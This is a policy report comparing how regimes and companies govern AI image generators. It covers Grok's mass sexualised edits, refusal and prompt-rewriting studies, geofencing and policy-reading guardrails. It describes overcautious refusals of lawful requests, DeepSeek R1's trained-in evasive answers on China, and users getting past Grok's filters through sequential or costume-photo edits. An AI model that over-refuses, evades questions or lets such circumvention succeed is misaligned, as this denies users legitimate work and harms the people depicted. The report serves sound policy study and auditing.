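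OpenAI loosened its rules in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Jang (2025), the company's head of model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, writing that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people create. The model had refused requests to make someone's eyes look more Asian or someone's body heavier, which implied that these features were offensive. OpenAI also began to allow swastikas in educational and cultural contexts.

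OpenAI created an opt-out list for public figures so that it would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. It did so even though its *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) acknowledged that the new generator brought new risks. A comment from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) suggested that politicians had either declined to opt out or not heard of the option. The Decoder named competition from the more permissive xAI as a possible reason for the change.

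OpenAI's rules of July 2025, in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), combined an opt-out with a consent requirement. Users could generate a public figure from a text request unless that person had opted out, but they needed explicit consent to edit a photograph of anybody. An opt-out disadvantages people who don't know that it exists, whereas China's Civil Code requires consent by default. OpenAI's current policy no longer separates text requests from photo edits in this way. What it allows now depends on whether the result could pass as authentic, so an obvious caricature of a minister seems to be allowed in both cases.

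### Midjourney and the names of leaders

By March 2023, Midjourney was refusing to draw Xi Jinping while still drawing other world leaders. Its founder, David Holz, had written on the chat service Discord in 2022 that the company wanted to "minimize drama". He considered giving people in China access to the tool more important than letting others make satire.

The block on images of Xi applied to users everywhere, so someone in Ohio could not make a cartoon of him that American law fully protects. China's Interim Measures were not yet in force and would not have required a block for users abroad. Holz's argument is strongest if refusing to block Xi would have deprived many Chinese users of a useful tool, but it doesn't explain why the block had to apply outside China.

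In March 2024 Midjourney also began blocking images of American politicians. According to GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics*, its founder, David Holz, did not want to spend all his time policing political speech. Weeks earlier the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tried to create election disinformation with popular image generators. It succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts overall and 65 per cent of those with Midjourney, producing images such as Joe Biden in a hospital bed and Donald Trump in a jail cell. After the change, GZERO could not get even a picture of the two men shaking hands. Midjourney's current guidelines do not name any leader, but they restrict offensive images and use in political campaigns.

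### Sora 2 and the right to say no

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, at the end of September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* shows that the company restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people. But the model could depict many famous people without an upload. Users made videos of the dead entertainers Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams, and MPR News (2025) reported that studios, unions and talent agencies objected.

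Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* describes the launch rule as an opt-out for celebrities. OpenAI disputed this in a joint statement on 20 October with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Cranston, an actor whose likeness had appeared in videos. OpenAI said that living people had always had to opt in and that it regretted the unintended videos. On either account, OpenAI had failed to block the videos, and it promised to strengthen its safeguards.

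Depictions of dead people needed a separate rule. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made videos of him making monkey noises during his most famous speech and his estate complained. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes the company as recognising "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, while holding that families should control how others use those figures' likenesses. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes* includes the objection that many dead people have no well-funded estate to complain for them. The rule could also let a family stop serious criticism of a historical figure, a power that few laws on the dead give.

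OpenAI has since closed the product. A notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) gives 26 April 2026 as the date.

### Card networks, app stores and advertisers

Legal uncertainty gives companies one reason to refuse to generate lawful images. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Fortune (2026) that liability for AI-generated images is unclear. A company that doesn't know whether Section 230 protects its generator may refuse a request if it doubts the image would be lawful.

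Social networks also forbid some legal content to keep advertisers. In November 2023 IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising on X after reports that advertisements had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, even though American law protects most such posts. An image generator that filled the same feed with swastikas would create the same problem.

App stores can set rules for any image generator with a phone app. Apple's guidelines forbid overtly sexual material, and Google requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive results. In January 2026, three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok from their stores. They argued that the sexual images on X broke the stores' terms, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A store can act on such a complaint within hours, without a trial.

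Payment companies have similar power. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where users share image models and add-on files, lost its card processor because it allowed AI-made explicit pictures. That month it banned material made to reproduce real people, clothed or not, partly to satisfy prospective payment partners. Most of the sexual pictures on the site did not show real people and were probably lawful in the United States.

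The First Amendment bars American officials from suppressing speech by threatening payment companies. The Seventh Circuit held this in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), when it stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off a site that carried adult advertisements. This limit does not apply to a card network that acts on its own initiative.

### How generators rewrite requests about other countries

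Companies also influence pictures by rewriting users' requests, which their policies barely mention. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this rewriting in three generators in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 English requests for everyday scenes, 20 in each of 14 categories such as housing, religion and politics. They then made a version of each request for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 requests including the originals.

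The researchers sent the requests to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They tried each refused request up to five times, or up to 25 times with DALL·E 3, where they wanted five pictures per request. They had planned to include xAI's generator, but xAI stopped showing developers the rewritten text at about that time.

DALL·E 3 refused 72 per cent of the political requests in Simplified Chinese about China. The rate was 66 per cent for Taiwan in Traditional Chinese, 52 per cent for Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50 per cent for Russia in Russian, but under 17 per cent for English-speaking places. These rates are probably shares of the 100 pictures the researchers wanted for each place, because 72 per cent of 20 requests isn't a whole number. Imagen, which the appendix on refusals calls Imagen 3, refused nothing. GPT-Image refused at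 most 20 per cent in any category. Its refusals were mostly in policing, immigration and politics, with no large differences between places.

The study did not test what caused the skew. The four places with the highest rates were all involved in a war or a territorial dispute. OpenAI's 2022 policy barred pictures of "major ongoing geopolitical events", and a filter built on that rule could produce this pattern. Deference to Beijing is an unlikely explanation, because it would not explain the results for Ukraine or Russia, and OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China.

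Language may also have contributed, because the language of the requests changed with the place. DALL·E 3 translated every request into English, and a poor translation could have triggered the filter. Or the rewriting model may have added a detail that a later filter rejected, such as a leader's name. The researchers couldn't check this because DALL·E 3 returned no rewritten text for refused requests. Sending English requests about China and Chinese requests about the United States would separate the effect of language from that of place.

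GPT-Image's more even results are consistent with OpenAI's looser 2025 rules. But the model, the rewriting system and the number of pictures also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the policy change caused those results.

Most requests produced a picture, and for these Urman and colleagues measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten text. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the lists for the versions with and without a place. A score of 0 means the place made no difference. The United States had the lowest scores (0.21 to 0.31 across the three systems), so the systems treated a scene with no stated place as roughly American. Requests in Finnish that named Finland had the highest, up to 0.47.

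A high score can be harmless, since a street in Egypt should look different from one in Ohio. The researchers therefore also measured whether the same few words appeared regardless of subject. For each place, they averaged the share of added vocabulary that was distinctive to the place and the share of requests that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For Swiss and Nordic places, 77 to 96 per cent of requests received at least one of those ten words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet". DALL·E 3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala nearby.

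To test whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes, the researchers gave original and rewritten requests to two open-weight models that do no rewriting of their own. With the rewritten requests, the second score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the other. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only when OpenAI's system had rewritten the request. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and curry even when the request had not been rewritten.

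This experiment is good evidence that rewriting adds stereotypes, but it covered only four English-speaking places, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland. An AI model described the pictures for the analysis, and the researchers checked only 150 of its descriptions.

### Editorial choice or private censorship?

Defenders of company rules compare a generator's refusal to a newspaper's right to reject a cartoon without giving a reason. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The case did not concern image generators, but a law that forced Midjourney to draw naked people or campaign posters would probably raise a similar objection. Users can also turn to SpaceXSI, which permits much that Midjourney forbids, or run an open-weight model if they have a suitable computer.

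Critics reply that a generator is closer to a pen than to a newspaper. A cartoonist whom an editor rejects can still draw, but many people who use generators can't, and would have no picture. A few companies also set limits for users in countries where the law doesn't require them and voters never asked for them. Midjourney, which states in its guidelines that "Our decision making process is not a democracy," did this when it restricted images of Xi.

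The differences in the table weaken this criticism of the generator companies, because they show that no single company currently decides which images people can generate. OpenAI's move towards looser rules while a permissive rival was growing weakens it further. The criticism is stronger against Apple, Google, Visa and Mastercard, because a user can leave Midjourney for Grok, but competing generators all depend on the same two app stores and card networks.

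Editorial choice is also a weak defence of hidden rewriting. Readers can see which cartoons a newspaper prints, but people who use these generators through a website can't see the text that replaced their own and usually can't turn the rewriting off. Companies could show users the new text, tell them which rule a refused request broke and let them appeal, all without having to produce images they object to. OpenAI already offers appeals against its enforcement decisions. It is unclear whether the Digital Services Act's duty to explain removals covers images a generator refuses to make.

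## How the Grok undressing scandal was handled in each regime

xAI already had a policy against pornographic likenesses when, around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot and image generator, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's xAI also owned X, so the same company made the pictures and published them.

### From one click to a partial block

Users had been asking Grok to remove women's clothes since at least May 2025. On 29 December, Musk announced that people on X could edit any image there with one click. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that someone previously had to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, a public reply such as "put her in a bikini" now did all of this at once.

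Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days starting then, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). On 8 January, the Internet Watch Foundation reported criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13, apparently made with Grok (*AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says*, 2026).

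X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January (some reports say the 9th). Everyone else could still use the "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app. On 14 January X announced that nobody could ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" any longer. It also said it would use geofencing, which applies different rules according to the country a user appears to be in, to block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where they were illegal. X would have to work out where that was. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own website and app.

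Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than the EU or the United States, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January. Both restored access within about three weeks, Malaysia after X announced more safeguards.

### Three million images or 1.8 million?

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that had tested Midjourney in 2024. It estimated that Grok posted 3,002,712 sexualised images over eleven days from 29 December, including 23,338 that probably showed children. CCDH extrapolated these totals from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, so each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classified the sample, and people then checked every image that appeared to show a child, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). The sample contained 12,995 sexualised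 images, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

Sampling error has little effect on the larger figure, which has a 95 per cent range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The range for children is proportionally much wider, about 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate depends on only 101 images.

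Classifier mistakes could matter more. The model had an F1 score of 95 per cent, which combines precision P (the share of flagged images that really were sexualised) and recall R (the share of sexualised images that it flagged) as 2PR/(P + R). If both were 95 per cent, false alarms and misses would cancel out. But the same score could come from perfect recall and 90.5 per cent precision, which would make the true total about 2.7 million, or from the reverse, which would make it about 3.3 million. The manual check removed false alarms among the images of children but couldn't find images of children that the model had missed.

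CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at the requests, so the total also includes invented people and anyone who asked for a picture of themselves. The total is therefore not a count of non-consensual images, and the smaller figure is not a minimum count of illegal images, although the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

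Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, separately counted only images of women, over the nine days from 31 December. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of all posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexual images of women. Both counts started from a similar total, so the two extra days explain little of the gap, and most of it comes from whom and what each team counted. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a third sample, from the last week of December, and found minimal clothing in 53 per cent of images. Of the people in those images, 81 per cent appeared to be women. This suggests that roughly 43 per cent of all images in the sample showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's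 share.

### After the restrictions

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. X did not announce its ban on revealing edits until the 14th, so the limit to paying users or an unannounced filter probably caused much of the fall. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

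Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people between 19 February and 27 March. They started with two million public conversations with Grok and kept the roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05 per cent of the sample) a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. The share falls to 2.94 per cent without the 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person pictured. Neither figure can be compared directly with CCDH's 65 per cent, because Fontana and colleagues counted only sexualised images that users had explicitly requested.

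Swimwear made up only 5.2 per cent of these cases, while 54.1 per cent involved a sexualised change of outfit, such as a bunny suit. Users also supplied a second photograph of a costume for Grok to copy, or asked for several small changes in turn. A filter that checks one request at a time will miss many of these requests. X could also have prevented some cases more simply by suspending the nine users who accounted for a fifth of all confirmed cases.

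In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than 460 million euros in a stock market filing.

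### Who is responsible, the user or the company?

X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok ("Literally zero"). Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) criticises the suit because xAI itself faces lawsuits over the same kind of material.

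Critics blame the product's design. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and she argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them in order to move fast and seem edgy. A user who asks for a nude of a stranger may be committing a crime, but that doesn't settle whether the company is also guilty, because on X Grok's own account produced the picture and posted it under the stranger's photograph.

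### The European Union: three inquiries and no decision

The European Commission opened a proceeding against X on 26 January under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These duties cover the risks of adding an image generator to a very large platform, whoever built the model.

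The issues in the European Commission's investigation of Grok include whether X sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's functions, the spread of illegal images, and the effects on gender-based violence and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission can impose interim measures or accept commitments from X (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). There is no record of it doing either for Grok, and the case was still open in early December.

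According to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026), X's 120 million euro fine of December 2025 concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, and in July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these breaches. The fine did not concern Grok's images, but access to data affects how much outsiders can learn about sexual deepfakes. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked research on them by the human rights group AlgorithmWatch.

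Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X because its European company is in Dublin, opened an inquiry in February. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing people's photographs, built data protection into the product and assessed the risks beforehand. No decision is on record. Canada's privacy commissioner completed a similar investigation of Grok in June and found violations of Canadian law.

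French prosecutors have gone furthest against individuals. They were already investigating X's algorithms when ministers reported Grok's images to them on 2 January, and they searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over in May. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which makes someone a suspect but is not a charge or a conviction. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that the head of the cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in late August. No later step is on record.

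### The United States: states and private plaintiffs

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 attorneys general called on xAI nine days later to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Baltimore sued in March under consumer protection law. No judgment or settlement in these matters is on record.

Several people depicted in the images have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case in New York in January, and three Tennessee teenagers sued in March over images a Grok user had made from pictures of them. A federal judge in California let the women in a proposed class action sue under pseudonyms. The judge also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether Section 230 protects xAI. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok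 On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a newer complaint alleges xAI trains Grok on its own abusive images. No court has tested that claim.

The Federal Trade Commission could not use the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule during the flood of Grok images, because the rule took effect only on 19 May. It could already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually keeps such investigations confidential, so it may have opened an inquiry into Grok without announcing it. The Act would also not have covered many of the pictures, because they showed people in bikinis rather than nude.

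Minnesota's ban on nudification services took effect on 1 August, and xAI sued to block it. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge asked why the company had waited three months to sue. It also argues that the law is too broad, which could become a serious First Amendment problem. On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, although the Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

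### What Chinese law would probably have required

China blocks X, so we can only infer how its rules would have applied to Grok. Before launch, xAI would probably have needed to complete a security assessment and a filing, and to set up a system for reviewing both users' requests and the results. A one-click button for editing strangers' pictures is also hard to reconcile with the provider's duty to prompt users to get separate consent from each person pictured.

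However, the standard's numerical tests might not have stopped it. The smallest permitted bank has 2,000 test questions, of which only 50 must cover the risk that includes violence and obscenity and 20 must cover unauthorised likenesses. A generator that failed all 70 and passed everything else would score 96.5 per cent, well above the 90 per cent pass mark. The refusal test has a similar weakness, since a generator could fail all 20 questions on violence and obscenity in a bank of 500 and still score 96 per cent, above the 95 per cent pass mark. Criminal liability for obscene images and the regulator's power to refuse a filing or suspend a service would probably have deterred xAI more than the tests.

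### Would existing EU law have been enough?

Vergnolle leans towards enforcing Europe's existing rules on AI rather than adding more. X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok belonged in those reports because it was part of X's service, or at least a related system. By December 2025, X had also received more than six months of warning about requests to undress women. If the Commission had insisted on an assessment before the launch, X would have had to explain the likely consequences of one-click editing of other people's photographs.

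But X did not need the Commission to approve its risk assessment before launching the button. It could have rated the danger as low, submitted its report and launched the same day. The Commission would then have had to prove that the assessment was inadequate. It does this slowly, whereas most of Grok's images appeared within nine days. For example, the Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary view on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

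The DSA's strictest duties also don't cover the small sites, often outside the EU, where Shultz and colleagues found most sexual deepfakes. They may not cover Grok's own website either, because it may not count as part of X. The new EU ban on generators without adequate safeguards applies to all of these, whatever their size, which is the best argument for it. Data protection law also applies to them, but mostly after someone has made the picture.

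The ban would not have applied to many of the January images, because a bikini or leotard often covers the body parts the ban lists. The DSA suits those images better, since it covers harm to women and to mental well-being even when an image contains no nudity. Neither law sets a fixed deadline for removing an image.

Vergnolle's argument therefore holds for X if the Commission acts before a launch, but not for the nudification sites. The ban won't fix slow enforcement either, because the Commission enforces both laws for a generator built into X. It has had since January to decide the simplest point in the DSA case, whether X had to send it a risk report on Grok and did so, and it still hasn't.

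## Running one product under three sets of rules

In January, X promised to block pictures of real people in bikinis only in countries where such pictures were illegal. Blocking content country by country is one of four ways to run an image generator under conflicting laws. A company can also apply the strictest rule everywhere, build separate products for separate markets, or stay out of a market.

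### The four designs

A company that applies the strictest rule everywhere combines all three regimes' bans into one list and runs the same filters for every user. It doesn't need to know where users are and has only one set of rules to test. But some users can't make pictures that their own law allows, as happened to people in Ohio when Midjourney blocked images of Xi Jinping worldwide. The company may also gain little, because following China's content rules abroad doesn't give it access to the Chinese market, which still requires a filing. A shared filter can also affect places unevenly, as DALL·E 3's political refusals did in tests by Urman and colleagues.

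"Strictest" is also hard to define. China's standard limits wrongful refusals as well as forbidden pictures, so a company that blocks every picture of a soldier or flag to be safe could still fail to meet the standard.

In the second design, the company applies a core set of rules everywhere and adds others by location. The core would ban sexual images of real children, for example, while the Chinese political rules would apply only in China. The service usually infers a user's location from the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and can compare it with the phone number, payment card or app store country on the account. Google has regional rules for its video generator, Veo. A reply to matstops in the Google developer forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation* quotes the documentation, which permits only the setting for adults when generating people with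 Veo 3 and 3.1 in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa.

Each added rule needs upkeep and can go wrong. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* (2026), a developer in Sweden reported that Veo rejected even the adult setting. A geofence can also cover one version of a product and miss another. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* quotes Google as saying it withholds photo editing by request in Texas and Illinois. Press reports pointed to the states' biometric data laws, but Google gave no reason. According to PetaPixel's *The Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal* (2025), the same feature was reportedly still available in other apps, web browsers and on iPhones.

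Location checks fail for users who disguise where they are connecting from, and they work poorly when a generator's operator sells access to other businesses. If a company in Frankfurt builds an app on the generator, all of the app's requests come from Frankfurt, including those made by users in Shanghai.

Some Chinese companies use the third design, which is to run separate products. ByteDance offers its image generator as Jimeng in mainland China and as Dreamina abroad, and Kuaishou has Chinese and international versions of Kling. Separate products let a company use different filters, labels and account checks, and in principle different models, but the company then has to test and fix two products. If both versions share a model, refusals that developers trained into it for China can also appear in the international version. No published test compares what the paired versions refuse, so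 outsiders can't tell how much they differ.

A company that stays out of a market avoids most of the compliance costs there but loses the customers. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China. The licence for Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 model does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). People in these places can still reach the products by disguising their location or downloading a copy.

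### What a Chinese political filter would cost elsewhere

The choice between one strict rule and geofencing depends on error rates that companies rarely publish. In an example with invented figures, a generator receives 1,000,000 requests a day from the EU and the United States. A separate filter handles the 5,000 that break rules shared by all three regimes, and the company applies a Chinese political filter to the rest.

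| Requests from the EU and US | Number a day | Share the political filter refuses | Refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break only Chinese political rules | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| Break none of the rules | 975,000 | 1% | 9,750 |

The political filter refuses 28,750 lawful requests a day, almost six for every request that breaks a shared rule. Of these refusals, 9,750 are mistakes, and the other 19,000 correctly apply Chinese rules to people whom those rules don't govern. Making the filter more accurate would reduce the first group but increase the second.

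Geofencing removes most of these refusals but lets some forbidden requests through. Suppose the generator also receives 500,000 requests a day from China and wrongly places 2 per cent of them elsewhere. Those 10,000 requests skip the political filter, and if 2 per cent of them break the political rules, 200 forbidden requests get through each day. In this example, the filter's own mistakes let more through. If 2 per cent of the 490,000 correctly placed requests also break the rules, that is 9,800 requests, and the filter misses 5 per cent of them, or 490.

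Location errors in the other direction would cause the filter to refuse some requests unnecessarily. If the company wrongly placed 2 per cent of the EU and American requests in China, the filter would refuse about 575 lawful requests a day.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If a cartoon is refused, a user in Ohio goes without an illustration, while one widely shared picture of a Chinese leader could lose the company its permission to operate in China. A company that earns most of its money there might therefore prefer to refuse the 28,750, even though users elsewhere would be the ones affected. A separate Chinese app would reduce the conflict, because its mandatory identity checks are much better evidence of where someone is than an IP address.

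### Guardrail models that read a policy

Geofencing requires a filter that can apply different rules to the same picture. An ordinary classifier learns fixed categories such as "nudity", and engineers have to retrain it when a rule changes. Newer guardrail models take a written policy and a picture as input and classify whether the picture breaks the policy. In principle, a company could switch from German to Chinese rules by changing the policy text.

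Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built one such model, described in *SAFEVISION*. A language model first turns the company's wording into a structured list of categories and definitions. SafeVision uses this list to classify an image and gives a reason in fewer than 30 words. For some training questions, the researchers removed the correct category from the policy and required the model to decline to answer, so that it would learn to follow the text rather than associations it had already learned. A faster mode skips the policy and picks from ten built-in categories, so it can't adapt to a country's rules.

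The policy-reading mode took 0.31 seconds per picture on one Nvidia H100 chip, while OpenAI's GPT-4o took about five seconds. At that speed, one chip would take about 87 hours to check a million pictures, and four chips would take about a day.

SafeVision was 92.0 per cent accurate on its developers' main benchmark but 71.4 per cent accurate on UnsafeBench, a set of pictures from another research group. It wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe pictures in the developers' benchmark and 16.3 per cent of those in UnsafeBench. A company should expect results closer to those on UnsafeBench until it has tested the model on its own users' pictures.

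Xu and colleagues also tested SafeVision on eight categories missing from its training, including gambling, cocaine and cults, giving it a written definition and four worked text examples for each. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as general-purpose models and much better than other specialised guardrails, but it did worse when given more than four examples. The smaller version, with 2 billion, kept using its original categories instead.

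This experiment shows that a guardrail can learn a new ban from text. For a generator used in several countries, the guardrail must also allow pictures that local rules permit. For example, SafeVision's built-in "political" category covers politicians, protests, flags and political cartoons, so a company that left it switched on in Europe or the United States would block a lot of lawful satire.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the policy matters by labelling the same 62 pairs of pictures under five policies. None of the pictures was unsafe under the loosest policy, and 59 per cent were unsafe under the strictest. Guardrails trained on one fixed policy did badly on the others.

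In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested policy changes more directly. They described 265 pictures by visible facts, such as whether one shows a weapon or comes from a historical record, and applied 28 policies to those facts. One policy, for mainstream social media, allows extremist symbols in historical records, while another, for schools, blocks them, so only the first would allow the Berlin street scene of 1936.

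Their main score counts a model as right only if it classifies the same picture correctly under both a policy that allows it and one that blocks it. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing would score about 25. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. The researchers' own model, trained on matched pairs of this kind, scored 72.1. But on policies that were new to it, it was right only 69.9 per cent of the time, against 78.3 per cent for Gemini. The researchers did not test SafeVision.

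The policies in this benchmark were mostly in English and much clearer than a statute. Before a guardrail could apply China's ban on harming the nation's image, someone at the company would have to decide which pictures harm it. The guardrail could then apply that decision quickly, but it wouldn't make the decision any more likely to match the regulator's.

### Where a refusal came from

A user who gets no picture usually can't tell whether a filter or the model refused. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals into three types. The paper covers text, but the types are also useful for understanding image generators.

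| Type of refusal | How to recognise it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The service returns a moderation error and no answer | A filter outside the model |
| Fixed message | Exactly the same words appear in reply to different requests | A filter outside the model |
| Generated refusal | The wording varies and often fits the request | The model's training |

The content-filter errors that Quelle and colleagues recorded for Kimi K3 belong to the first type. So does a message that Veo did not permit pictures of humans for video generation "in your country", which a user in Spain quoted in *Any chance Veo2 lifting restrictions on using human images?*. Users can tell from an error like this that a regional rule caused the refusal, but most errors don't include that information.

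Noels and colleagues looked for generated refusals by having a second language model compare each remaining answer with a Wikipedia summary. Models generate text partly at random, so a request that was refused once may get an answer when someone repeats it. A generated refusal also may not be censorship, because the model may actually lack information about the politician.

An image model produces only pictures, so a politely worded refusal comes from the language model that receives the request. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that one service, FLUX1.1-Pro, returned a black picture, the visual equivalent of a fixed message, when its filter was triggered.

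Cheng and colleagues tested five versions of image generators with harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as one for a video game scene about smuggling. DALL·E 3 refused 18.5 per cent of them through its programming interface but 51.7 per cent through ChatGPT's website. For requests about individuals' private information, the rates were 7.5 and 88.0 per cent. Both services used the same image generator, so the difference probably comes from the controls around it. The researchers chose requests that were likely to be refused, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, an auditor who tests only the programming interface can miss most of the refusals that people see on the website.

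Counting refusals does not detect images that leave something out. In a study of text, Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. Baidu's chatbot rarely refused questions about Chinese political figures but, by this measure, often omitted accusations against them. However, the models agreed on accusations against only nine of these figures. An auditor could adapt the method to images by asking several generators for the tanks of June 1989 and checking whether one of them always shows a parade instead.

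### Why open-weight models escape geofencing

Geofencing works only if each request passes through a server that the company controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, and nothing checks which country that computer is in. A developer can refuse downloads from certain countries, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on. Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 has the same weakness. It gives a designer in Lyon no permission to use the model, but the model still works there.

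Refusals trained into a model's weights remain when someone else runs the model. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1, a text model, running locally without any of the company's filters. On political questions about China, R1 still refused or gave a stock answer in China's favour, in both cases skipping the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research showing that this behaviour appears in several languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's answers.

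Running the weights locally is the best way to test whether a refusal comes from the model, though it can't show what the company's own service would add.

A developer of open-weight models can train one set of refusals into a model for the whole world or publish different models for different markets. It can't keep one shared set of rules and add local ones over it, and users can retrain any model it publishes. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions about China that the original avoided.

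### A checklist for judging a deployment

Suppose a museum in Munich is preparing an exhibition and asks for a picture of a Berlin street in 1936 with swastika flags, and the generator refuses. Five questions help judge the refusal and the system behind it.

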